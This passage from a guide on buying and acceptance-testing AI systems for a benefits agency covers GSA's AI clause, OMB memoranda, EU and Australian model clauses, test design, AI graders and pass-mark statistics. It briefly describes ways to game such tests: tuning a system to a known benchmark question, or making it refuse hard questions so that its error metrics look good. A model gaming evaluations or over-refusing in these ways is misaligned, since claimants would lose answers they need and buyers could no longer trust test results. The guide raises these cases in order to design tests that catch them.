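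If the agency terminates for cause, it can also recover reasonable decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order. On a $400,000 order, the vendor would pay at most $100,000. If shutting the assistant down and moving its records cost $130,000, the agency would bear the remaining $30,000. The cap applies to these decommissioning costs, and an agency that wants compensation for claimants' losses needs another basis.

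### What changed between the drafts

GSA circulated the March draft for its Multiple Award Schedule, a programme of standing contracts with commercial suppliers. It published a second draft on 17 June 2026 with *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), a request for comments in which it already mentioned a deviation as a possible next step. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that the June draft was milder than the March draft in most respects but stricter on "unbiased AI".

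| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a truthful, neutral system | A duty to "ensure" it, with no effort qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; most of the neutrality language gone |
| Tools for government benchmarks | Vendor must provide them | Vendor must provide them | Vendor must make "best efforts" to provide them |
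| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | The same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Percentage cap set by the contracting officer; written notice and a chance to remedy come first | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Vendor answers for their compliance with the whole clause | "Due diligence" over four defined roles, each with its own supplementary clause | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors; terms passed down where they handle government data |

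The final text gives the government a broader right to stop using a system but a weaker claim that the vendor broke a promise about accuracy. That may be a good exchange for an agency with an alternative ready, because it can switch off the assistant without a dispute, but an agency that has closed its telephone line would find the right much harder to use.

The clause also relied less on NIST over time. The March draft required system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", such as system cards (short published descriptions of what a system does and how its developer tested it). This covered only documentation, so a vendor could have complied without running any new tests. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft aligned its four supply-chain roles with the same framework. GSA then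 deleted those role definitions from the final clause. Neither Will nor Zava lists the NIST documentation requirement among the final terms. A buyer that wants it should look for it in RGO-2026-01 and, to be safe, write it into the order.

### Objections to undisclosed benchmarks

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, objected in July to the government's plan to use its own benchmarks without disclosing them. The June draft set no limits on how often agencies could test, what they could test or which methods they could use. The association argued that vendors cannot design a product to meet a standard they cannot see, and that agencies might reach different conclusions about the same product. It asked the government to give advance notice, limit how often agencies test and use widely accepted public benchmarks.

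The reason to keep the test questions secret is the same as for any held-out test set. A vendor that knew the agency would ask about one appeal deadline could write that deadline into the system's standing instructions and get a perfect score, even if the system still got other deadlines wrong. Public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to this, and they would not cover the agency's rulebook.

But the agency can keep the questions secret and still disclose the topics, the marking guide and the pass mark. The vendor then knows that it must get appeal deadlines right, but not which cases the agency will use. The association's objection is persuasive only if the agency hides the standard as well as the questions.

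Running a benchmark on a live system exposes the questions to the vendor, and usually to the upstream provider, because they pass through those companies' servers. The March draft treated benchmarks as government data, which it barred vendors from using to train or improve their models. This restriction helps, but an agency would struggle to detect a violation, so it should replace some questions before each test.

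In June, GSA made one concession on disclosure. It would have to explain the basis for an adverse finding under the unbiased AI principles, with confidentiality protections, so that the vendor could fix the problem. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that the June draft did not define a failure to remedy or set a deadline for the remedy, and suggested a stated period, such as 30 or 60 days.

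The Business Software Alliance also said that many vendors cannot yet offer automated test tools. GSA's change from "must provide" to "best efforts" addresses that complaint, but it may leave the agency without a test it can run. A fixed delivery date would have given vendors time to build the tools and still provided the agency with a test.

### The dispute over "unbiased AI principles"

An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The June draft turned these principles into requirements that a model "must be truthful" and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The Coalition responded that no available model can guarantee truthful output and that nobody can test for neutrality without objective criteria. It added that a vendor could configure everything correctly and still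 be liable for behaviour the upstream provider had trained into the model.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were also among those with major concerns about the principles or the treatment of open-source AI, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA held a public listening session on 14 July, where, according to Alston & Bird, its officials asked for specific, actionable suggestions. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) later filed comments on the last day of the comment period.

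Civil-liberties groups worried about how officials might use the principles, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology raised as a key concern in a joint letter. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to the final clause, which drops the list of principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University responded "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version would do much less harm, but warned that an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its politics.

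Some of the disputed language remains. Agencies can still request documents and testing methods tied to the principles, and evaluate a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. If a claimant asks the benefits assistant why a payment fell and it mentions a change of policy, one marker might see a helpful explanation and another an ideological comment. Without a marking guide, their scores would reflect their own views as much as the assistant's behaviour. The vagueness is more serious because the agency can suspend the model at any time without first showing that the vendor breached a duty.

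The supply-chain changes followed industry comments more closely. Nvidia argued that obligations should follow the data, "not the model's authorship". GSA now requires vendors to flow down the clause (impose its terms on their own suppliers) only where those suppliers handle government data. A company that only publishes a model for others to download is therefore exempt, but the benefits assistant's upstream provider probably is not, because it receives every claimant's question. The Coalition warned that large model providers will not negotiate their standard terms for one customer's contract, and the final wording does not solve that problem.

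### The OMB memoranda behind the clause

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage their spending and technology, has issued three memoranda that explain why GSA wants these rights. The memoranda bind agencies, and a vendor has no duties under them until an agency writes those duties into a contract.

M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test "high-impact" systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. High-impact systems are broadly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A system that decides benefit claims would qualify, but an assistant that only explains the rules may not. GSA's benchmarks apply to the system as deployed, but M-25-21 requires testing before deployment, so an agency with a high-impact system should also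 secure access to a working copy before launch.

M-25-22, issued the same day, covers how agencies buy AI. The Coalition quotes its instruction to communicate "clear and specific requirements" to vendors, which is hard to reconcile with a benchmark whose standard the vendor never sees. The Business Software Alliance relies on a different instruction, to let vendors complete their own testing and evaluation where appropriate. Vendor testing is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate work on general properties of a model, such as whether it resists common attacks. It works less well for the appeal deadlines, which the agency's own staff are better able to judge.

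The December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 applies the unbiased AI principles to procurement. Crowell & Moring says it imposed transparency, documentation and disclosure obligations on contractors and told agencies to revise their procurement policies. The Business Software Alliance thought GSA could have implemented it by asking vendors for commercially reasonable efforts, and the final clause's "reasonable efforts" wording is close to that proposal. The executive order and the memorandum still stand, so an agency may add a stricter term of its own to an order. A vendor should therefore read the whole order before assuming that GSA's softer wording governs.

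### The EU's clauses and the AI Act

European public buyers can use voluntary model clauses for AI procurement, which a community of procurement specialists prepared with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. The Act's high-risk list includes evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. An assistant that explains appeal deadlines would probably fall outside the list, but one that tells claimants whether they qualify could fall within it.

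The full version follows the duties that the Act places on the "provider" of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In the benefits example, this is usually the vendor, not the upstream company. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to its purpose. This is firmer than NIST's framework because the provider must set a threshold before the test. The provider chooses the number, however, so a buyer that wants a particular error rate still has to negotiate it.

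Article 15 also requires the company to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions for use. If the instructions give an accuracy of 97% on questions about deadlines, the contract can make that figure the pass mark on an agreed test and state what happens if the system misses it. The buyer should first ask what the company tested, because a system that scores 97% on simple questions written by engineers may score much lower on claimants' own questions.

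The model clauses turn these duties into promises to the buyer. The vendor tests the system before delivery, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks, and hands over records of the risks it found and the tests it ran. For the benefits agency, this would be clearly better than GSA's clause, because testing in its own environment could reveal a wrong deadline before any claimant saw it. Annexes let the parties record the required accuracy and the measures for achieving it.

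The clauses are not a complete contract, because they leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main agreement. If the agency attached them to an agreement that made payment due on delivery, the vendor could invoice it for the full price even if the report showed that 6% of the deadlines were wrong. The agency needs a separate acceptance clause that makes payment depend on the test result.

Article 25(4) of the Act addresses the concern of GSA's critics that a vendor may be unable to get what it needs from upstream suppliers. It requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are generally exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not. The vendor can therefore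 cite a legal duty when it asks for test results or notice of changes. The article sets no minimum notice period, and it gives the agency no contract with the upstream company. It also applies only to high-risk systems, so the vendor of an assistant that merely explains rules would have to bargain for this help.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its main high-risk duties, including Article 25(4). In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A buyer signing a contract now should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act. It can also avoid depending on that date by making the tests a contractual duty from signature.

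The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial testing. The agency may learn something from these tests about the model underneath its assistant, but they would not show whether an attacker could use the vendor's search step to extract another claimant's records.

### Templates from Australia and US local governments

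Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes AI model clauses that government buyers can adapt. The clauses distinguish between a seller that uses AI to do its own work, such as a consultant drafting a report, and a seller that supplies an AI system. Buyers should treat the two differently because a consultant can check and correct a report before delivering it, while nobody checks an AI assistant's answer before a claimant reads it. For supplied systems, the clauses include testing and monitoring terms that the buyer completes with its own requirements. A buyer that leaves those requirements vague will have the same difficulty as one that copied NIST's outcomes.

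The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly state and local public agencies that San José helped start in 2023, offers a Vendor Agreement with standard AI terms. Its companion AI FactSheet is a form on which a vendor describes a system's training and test data, performance metrics, update procedure and the conditions in which it performs poorly. A vendor can fill in one form for many customers, which suits a small city with no AI specialists and little bargaining power.

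The FactSheet can also help the agency plan its own testing. If the vendor writes that the assistant performs poorly on questions in Spanish, the agency knows to include Spanish questions in its test. However, the entries are the vendor's own account, and listing a metric does not commit the vendor to achieving it. The agency can add that commitment by attaching the completed form to the contract, naming the test that will check each figure and stating the consequence of a lower score.

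The table compares the main terms.

| Subject | GSA clause | EU clauses, high-risk version | Australian clauses and GovAI templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | No pass mark; the agency may benchmark the deployed system | Vendor tests before delivery; the main contract governs acceptance and payment | Australia: the buyer supplies the requirements for testing. GovAI: the vendor discloses its metrics and the buyer sets the pass mark |
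| Monitoring | Agency may run benchmarks; vendor makes "best efforts" to provide tools | Vendor keeps managing risks and the system records events in logs | Australia: terms on monitoring for the buyer to complete. GovAI: disclosed weaknesses show the buyer what to sample |
| Red-teaming | Benchmarks may cover safety; the agency adds the rules of attack and the attempt budget | Vendor protects the system against attacks; the buyer adds an exercise and attempt budget | The buyer adds both |
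| Change notice | Seven days after the vendor identifies a harmful material change; "reasonable efforts" to provide a 30- or 15-day evaluation window | Vendor keeps the technical documentation current; the buyer adds a notice period | GovAI: the vendor describes its update procedure and the buyer adds a deadline. Australia: the buyer should state a deadline in the order |
| Remedy | Suspension at any time; after termination for cause, decommissioning costs up to 25% of the affected order | Vendor corrects a system that does not comply; the main contract governs liability | The buyer links each failed test to a remedy in its main contract |

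## Designing the acceptance test

The published clauses leave the buyer to design the acceptance test, which determines whether the buyer has to accept and pay for the system. The benefits agency has to choose the questions, define a wrong answer, find someone to mark the answers and record exactly which system gave them. It should settle all this before it signs, while it can still go to another vendor.

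### The task, its users and the costly mistakes

The description "answers questions about benefits" is too vague to test. A more useful one is "explains the agency's published rules on appeals, earnings and proof of tenancy to claimants in English and Spanish, and refers everything else to the telephone line." With that wording, a marker can fail an answer that offers advice on a divorce, because the assistant should have referred the claimant to the telephone line.

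The description should cover the users too. Claimants type on phones, leave out dates, ask two things at once and sometimes misunderstand their own letters. The vendor's engineers would probably write tidier questions, which the assistant would probably handle better.

The agency then lists the possible mistakes and whom each would harm. Mistakes about the same fact can do very different amounts of harm. If claimants have 30 days to appeal and the assistant tells them 40, some will lose the right to appeal. If it tells them 20, most will hurry, although someone who asks on day 25 may give up.

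A single accuracy score hides these differences. If one question in fifty is about appeal deadlines, and the assistant gets all of those wrong but 99% of the others right, its overall accuracy is still about 97% (0.98 × 0.99). The test therefore needs a separate metric for each type of serious mistake.

| Mistake | Who pays for it | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a deadline later than the real one | The claimant, who may lose an appeal | Share of deadline questions answered with too late a date |
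| Tells an eligible person not to apply | The claimant, who loses the payment | Share of eligible test claimants turned away |
| Relies on a repealed rule | The claimant, and the agency when it corrects the case | Share of answers that depend on a passage missing from the current rulebook |
| Refuses a question within its task | The claimant, who waits on the telephone, and the agency, which staffs it | Share of in-scope questions refused |
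| Gives a correct answer that people misunderstand | The claimant | Share of a claimant panel who choose the right next step |

The refusal metric is there because a vendor could otherwise pass the first three by making the assistant decline anything difficult.

### Defining an error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and at least four major Texas hospitals used its products. The state investigated and concluded that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate", according to a September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal it believed it had stated its rate accurately. The two sides settled without a ruling on whether the rate was accurate.

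A hospital could not have checked the advertised figure without knowing what "severe" meant and what the company was counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product writes 100,000 summaries of 20 statements each, and reviewers find two severe errors. The advertised claim would be false if the company were counting errors per summary (2 per 100,000) but true if it were counting them per statement (0.1 per 100,000). If the reviewers also found 400 lesser errors, each in a different summary, about one summary in 250 would contain an error.

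Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the settlement requires Pieces to disclose what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. Pieces also agreed not to make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, expected the requirements to run through 2029. Pieces made these promises to the state, so a hospital that wants to hold the company to an error rate still has to put the rate and its definition in its own contract.

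For the benefits assistant, the definition could read:

> A "Serious Error" is an answer that would cause a claimant who followed it to miss a deadline, lose a payment or fail to claim one. The "Serious Error Rate" is the number of test questions whose answers contain at least one Serious Error, divided by the number of test questions the Agency asked.

This measure counts questions, so a long answer with three serious errors counts once. It also requires the marker to consider what a claimant would do, which avoids arguments over whether a misleading answer was technically a "hallucination".

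### Why another organisation's score is not enough

A vendor may offer a public benchmark score in place of this work. The benchmark doesn't cover the agency's rulebook, and its score usually reflects only the underlying model, while the assistant's mistakes may come from its search step or instructions. Anyone can download the benchmark questions, so the developer may have trained the model on them, perhaps by accident.

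A vendor's own validation study is better evidence because it tests the actual product, but it tests it on people other than the buyer's users. Hospitals learned how much this difference can matter from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

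In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on almost 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

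Epic and the Michigan team measured the model's performance differently, and Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had acted, since a prediction is of little use by then. Epic replied that the team had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

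A model's score can depend heavily on which predictions the test counts. In a later Michigan study, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the older Epic model scored 87% when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. A contract promising "at least 80% accuracy" would have let the vendor use the first figure to pass.

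Epic released a new model in 2022 that uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. It had started work in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The replacement is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, close to or above Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). But the sites still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, and the share of correct alerts ranged from 13% to 26%. The researchers recommend that each health system validate the model locally.

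Vendors' figures sometimes hold up elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests and found 0.79 for Epic's index of patient deterioration, against 0.80 from Epic's own sites. For the first sepsis model it found 0.65, with a range of 0.54 to 0.72 in one study of nine hospitals. A buyer reading the vendor's documentation could not tell which of the two models' figures would hold for its own patients.

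### Where the test cases come from and who holds them

The agency's best source of test cases is the questions claimants have asked by telephone, email and web form. Staff remove names and claim numbers but don't correct spelling or fill in missing details. Past questions include too few of the rare cases where a mistake would be serious, so caseworkers should write extra cases about deadlines and eligibility. Advisers at a tenants' group or legal aid office could add situations the agency seldom hears about, such as a claimant whose letter went to an old address.

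Each case needs a correct answer, based on a dated edition of the rulebook. Two caseworkers should write it independently. If they disagree, the rule may be ambiguous, and the agency should settle what the rule means before marking the assistant's answer wrong.

The agency can then give the vendor some of the cases as a practice set, to show what it expects and help the vendor improve the assistant, and keep the rest as a held-out test set. If the assistant scores 98% on the practice set and 88% on the held-out set, the vendor has probably corrected individual answers without fixing the cause of the errors.

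The agency should split the cases by situation, keeping all versions of one situation in either the practice set or the held-out set. If the practice set includes a claimant who worked three days in a bakery, a held-out claimant who worked three days in a café tests almost the same thing.

The agency or an independent assessor should hold the secret set, and only the people running the test should have access. After the test, the vendor needs to see the questions the assistant failed, both to fix the assistant and to challenge marking errors. Those questions then move to the practice set, so the agency should write enough secret questions for at least one retest.

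Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform also provides "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas. These grades could help the vendor choose a model to rent, but the agency would still have to test the assistant built on it.

### Who grades the answers

Caseworkers are the natural markers, as they are for the weekly samples. Two should mark each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. At three minutes an answer, the first two markers will need 50 hours between them to mark 500 answers. The agency should record how often they disagree. If they disagree on one answer in ten, the marking guide needs revision before anyone can use the results to refuse payment.

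An AI model can mark the same 500 answers in minutes, and the vendor may suggest using one. In the 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked models and people which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It was much less reliable at marking mathematics, where a wrong answer could mislead it even on problems it could solve. It got 14 of 20 gradings wrong without a reference answer and 3 of 20 wrong with one. The agency should therefore give any AI grader the caseworkers' answers.

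In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models on a task closer to the agency's, marking short factual answers against reference answers. Even the best graders' scores could differ from people's by up to five percentage points, and the graders tended to be lenient. A five-point difference matters little when ranking several chatbots, but it could hide the whole problem if the assistant gets 5% of deadlines wrong.

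Much stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, and current graders probably do better. But an agreement figure from trivia questions may not hold for benefits law, just as Epic's figure did not hold at Michigan, so the agency has to measure agreement on its own answers.

The percentage of matching marks is a poor measure of how well an AI grader agrees with human markers when most answers are right. Suppose caseworkers mark 400 answers and find 20 wrong. An AI grader catches 12 of those and wrongly fails 4 of the 380 good answers. It agrees with the caseworkers on 388 answers, or 97%, but misses 40% of the mistakes and reports an error rate of 4% instead of the true 5%. A grader that passed every answer would still reach 95% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two markers would reach by chance, is about 0.65 for the first grader and zero for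 the second.

For this check, a contract can specify what share of wrong answers the grader must catch and what share of right answers it may fail. It should also fix the grader's model version and instructions, and require a new check if either changes. The grader's model should preferably come from a different company than the assistant's, since Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to favour their own text. Even then, people should mark every answer about deadlines or eligibility, because there are relatively few of them and a missed mistake can have serious consequences.

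### Recording the configuration

A test result applies only to the version of a product that was tested. All four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study had fine-tuned the model on their own patients' records before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not estimate how it performs without fine-tuning. A hospital that skipped this step would be using a version that the study did not test.

For the assistant, Schedule 1 should record the following:

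- the exact version identifier of the rented model, and the settings that control how much its answers vary
- the full text of the standing instructions
- the edition of the rulebook, how the vendor divided it into passages, and how many passages the search step retrieves
- every safety filter, including the provider's, with its settings
- any other information the assistant receives, such as the date or the page the claimant is on

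Filters are easy to forget. If a vendor tests without them and adds them at launch, a filter for violent content could block a claimant's question about whether leaving an abusive partner affects a housing payment. The date matters too, because an assistant that isn't given today's date cannot determine whether a deadline has passed.

The vendor can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The agency then compares the codes from the test with those from the live system. This doesn't work for the rented model, because the vendor has no copy of it, so the parties have to rely on the version identifier and the provider's assurance that it always refers to the same model.

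### What acceptance changes in law

A buyer can legally accept a system by doing nothing, even if the buyer is not satisfied with it. Almost every US state has enacted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on the sale of goods. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-606*, a buyer who has had a reasonable opportunity to inspect goods accepts them by telling the seller that they conform to the contract, by agreeing to keep them despite their faults, or by failing to reject them effectively. An act inconsistent with the seller's ownership can also count as acceptance.

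Under the Maine Legislature's *§2-607. Effect of acceptance; notice of breach*, a buyer that has accepted goods must pay the contract rate and can no longer reject them. It keeps its other remedies, such as damages, but must notify the seller of a breach within a reasonable time and prove the breach. An agency that tests after acceptance may therefore find the same errors as one that tests before, but have a much weaker bargaining position.

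The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-608* allows a buyer to revoke its acceptance only if a fault substantially impairs the value of the goods to that buyer. The buyer must also have accepted the goods either because it reasonably assumed the seller would cure the fault, or without discovering the fault because it was hard to discover or the seller gave assurances. The buyer must revoke within a reasonable time and notify the seller. Suppose the agency accepts the assistant after a careful test, then finds that it gives wrong deadlines to people who write in Spanish. If Spanish was part of the task and the agency never tested it, the vendor will argue that the fault was easy to discover.

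Probably none of this applies to a hosted assistant, because Article 2 of the UCC covers goods. In *Marquette University v. Kuali Inc*, a software bug counted some entries twice and pushed a university's grant application over the $3.75 million limit. The university lost the grant and sued for almost $4.5 million. Its contract limited the remedy for a breach of warranty to termination and a refund of prepaid fees, and the university hoped to escape that limit through the UCC. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin ruled for the vendor in 2022. The software itself was essentially free, so the university was paying more than $37,000 a year for hosting and support. The court held that the contract was mainly for services and that the UCC did not apply.

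The same court noted that most courts treat ordinary software as goods, and another court might weigh a different hosting contract differently. *Installation Failure* (Gottlieb 2015) describes judges routinely asking whether a software deal is predominantly for goods or services. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Proposes Adoption of 2022 UCC Amendments for Hybrid Transactions* explains that the 2022 amendments soften this all-or-nothing test by applying Article 2 to the goods in a mixed deal. Even in a state that has enacted them, the amendments may not help an agency that receives no copy of the software.

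If a system narrowly fails the test, the agency's right to reject it could depend on whether Article 2 or the common law governs the contract. Article 2 generally lets a buyer reject goods that depart from the contract in any respect, whereas the common law, which governs services, is more tolerant of minor departures. Gottlieb cites *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, in which a builder was not liable for using a different brand of pipe of equal quality. A vendor whose assistant scores 94.8% against a pass mark of 95% might argue that it has substantially performed. The agency can prevent this argument by making each pass mark an express condition of acceptance and payment.

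The agency should also write the rest of the acceptance rules into the contract. Many vendors propose deemed acceptance, under which the buyer accepts the system automatically unless it rejects it within, say, ten days. Their reason is fair, since a buyer could otherwise use the product for months without finishing its test. Ten days could be enough for two caseworkers to mark 500 answers, but the agency must also settle their disagreements and run the claimant panel, and the period may start before the test site works. As a compromise, the contract can start the ten days only when the vendor has supplied a working test site, and require a written reminder before silence counts as acceptance.

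A trial period for the assistant needs similar care. If the trial turns into a paid subscription on day 31, the agency has in effect agreed to deemed acceptance. The contract should state that trial use, live use and payment do not count as acceptance. Sweeney (2026), in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, also recommends agreeing on a baseline and written success measures before launch, and tying part of the vendor's payment to the results.

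If the assistant fails only on a few minor points, the agency can accept it conditionally, with a list of repairs, a deadline and part of the price held back. The agency should record that it is accepting because the vendor has promised to make those repairs. Under section 2-608, a buyer who knowingly accepts a fault without assuming it would be repaired cannot later revoke acceptance because of that fault.

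### An acceptance schedule for the benefits assistant

This could serve as Schedule 3 of the agency's contract once the parties have agreed the thresholds.

> 1. Task. The Assistant explains the Agency's published rules on appeals, earnings and proof of tenancy to claimants in English and Spanish. It refers other questions to the Agency's telephone line.
>
> 2. System. By ____, the Vendor shall provide the configuration in Schedule 1 on a private test site. It shall not change that configuration until the Agency reports the result.
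>
> 3. Questions. The Agency shall give the Vendor ____ practice questions by ____. It shall then ask the Assistant ____ held-out questions, including ____ about appeal deadlines, based on the rulebook dated ____. The Vendor shall use the held-out questions only to run the test and repair failures.
>
> 4. Grading. Two caseworkers shall mark each answer independently under Schedule 2, and a third shall settle disagreements. The Agency may use an AI grader for answers that do not concern deadlines or eligibility if, on ____ answers that caseworkers have marked, the grader fails at least ____% of the wrong answers and no more than ____% of the right ones.
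>
> 5. Pass marks. The Assistant passes only if it meets every limit below, under the rule for statistical uncertainty in ____.

| Measure | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| Serious Error Rate, all questions | No more than ____% |
| Appeal deadlines later than the real one | No more than ____% of deadline questions |
| Eligible test claimants turned away | No more than ____% |
| Answers that rely on a repealed rule | No more than ____% |
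| In-scope questions refused | No more than ____% |
| Panel members who choose the right next step | At least ____% |
| Agreed questions answered correctly all ten times | At least ____% |

> 6. Result. The Agency shall report the result within ____ working days of receiving the test site, with the questions, answers and marks for every failure. The Vendor may challenge a mark within ____ working days.
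>
> 7. Failure. The Vendor shall repair the Assistant within ____ working days, and the Agency shall retest it with new questions. After ____ failed tests, the Agency may reject the Assistant, end the contract and recover all fees paid.
>
> 8. Acceptance. The Agency accepts the Assistant by signing a certificate, which may list repairs, deadlines and the sum it will withhold until the Vendor completes them. Trial use, live use and payment are not acceptance. If the Agency misses its deadline in paragraph 6 and does not report within ____ working days of a written reminder, it accepts the Assistant.
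>
> 9. Faults found later. Within ____ months of acceptance, the Agency may withdraw its acceptance if it shows that the accepted configuration did not meet a limit in paragraph 5 and that a reasonable test would not have revealed this. It then has the same rights as if it had rejected the Assistant.

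## Setting the pass mark and the sample size

Schedule 3 still has blanks for its limits and numbers of questions, which the agency has to fill in together. A bad system can score well on a small test by luck, so a 5% error limit offers much less protection on 50 questions than on 5,000.

### Why "95% accuracy" is incomplete

Suppose the contract requires "95% accuracy" and the assistant correctly answers 480 of 500 held-out questions, or 96%. The vendor considers this a pass. The agency replies that it is buying an assistant to answer the questions claimants will ask next year, and that a different 500 questions would have produced a different score.

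The clause could refer to either of two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The agency cares about generalized accuracy, so the contract should specify it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to estimate it by treating the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The test score then estimates generalized accuracy, with a margin of error that depends on the number of questions.

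The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another. For 480 correct out of 500, it is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 500), or about 0.88 percentage points. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the score gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 94.6%. If the parties repeated the test many times, a bound calculated this way would be above the true rate only about 5% of the time. The test has not shown that the assistant meets the promised 95%, because the bound is below that rate. A score of 1,920 out of 2,000 is also 96%, but its standard error is half as large, so the bound is about 95.3%, which is above the promised rate.

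This formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time when a test had 100 questions. If a system makes no errors at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved it perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice.

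For 480 out of 500, the Wilson lower bound is 94.3% and the exact lower bound is 94.2%. For 1,920 out of 2,000, both are about 95.2%. A few tenths of a point could decide whether the agency has to pay, so the contract should name the formula. The exact method is slightly strict on vendors, but it never exceeds its stated error rate, and the parties can convert it into a simple count that anyone can check without a statistician. To show 95% accuracy with 95% confidence on 500 questions, the assistant must answer at least 484 correctly.

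### Dividing the risk between vendor and buyer

Manufacturers and their customers dealt with this problem long before AI by using acceptance sampling. The customer inspects a random sample from a delivery and accepts the whole delivery if the sample contains no more than an agreed number of defects. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) defined a "supplier" risk and a "purchaser" risk. In an AI contract, the vendor's risk is the chance that an adequate system fails the test, and the buyer's risk is the chance that an inadequate one passes.

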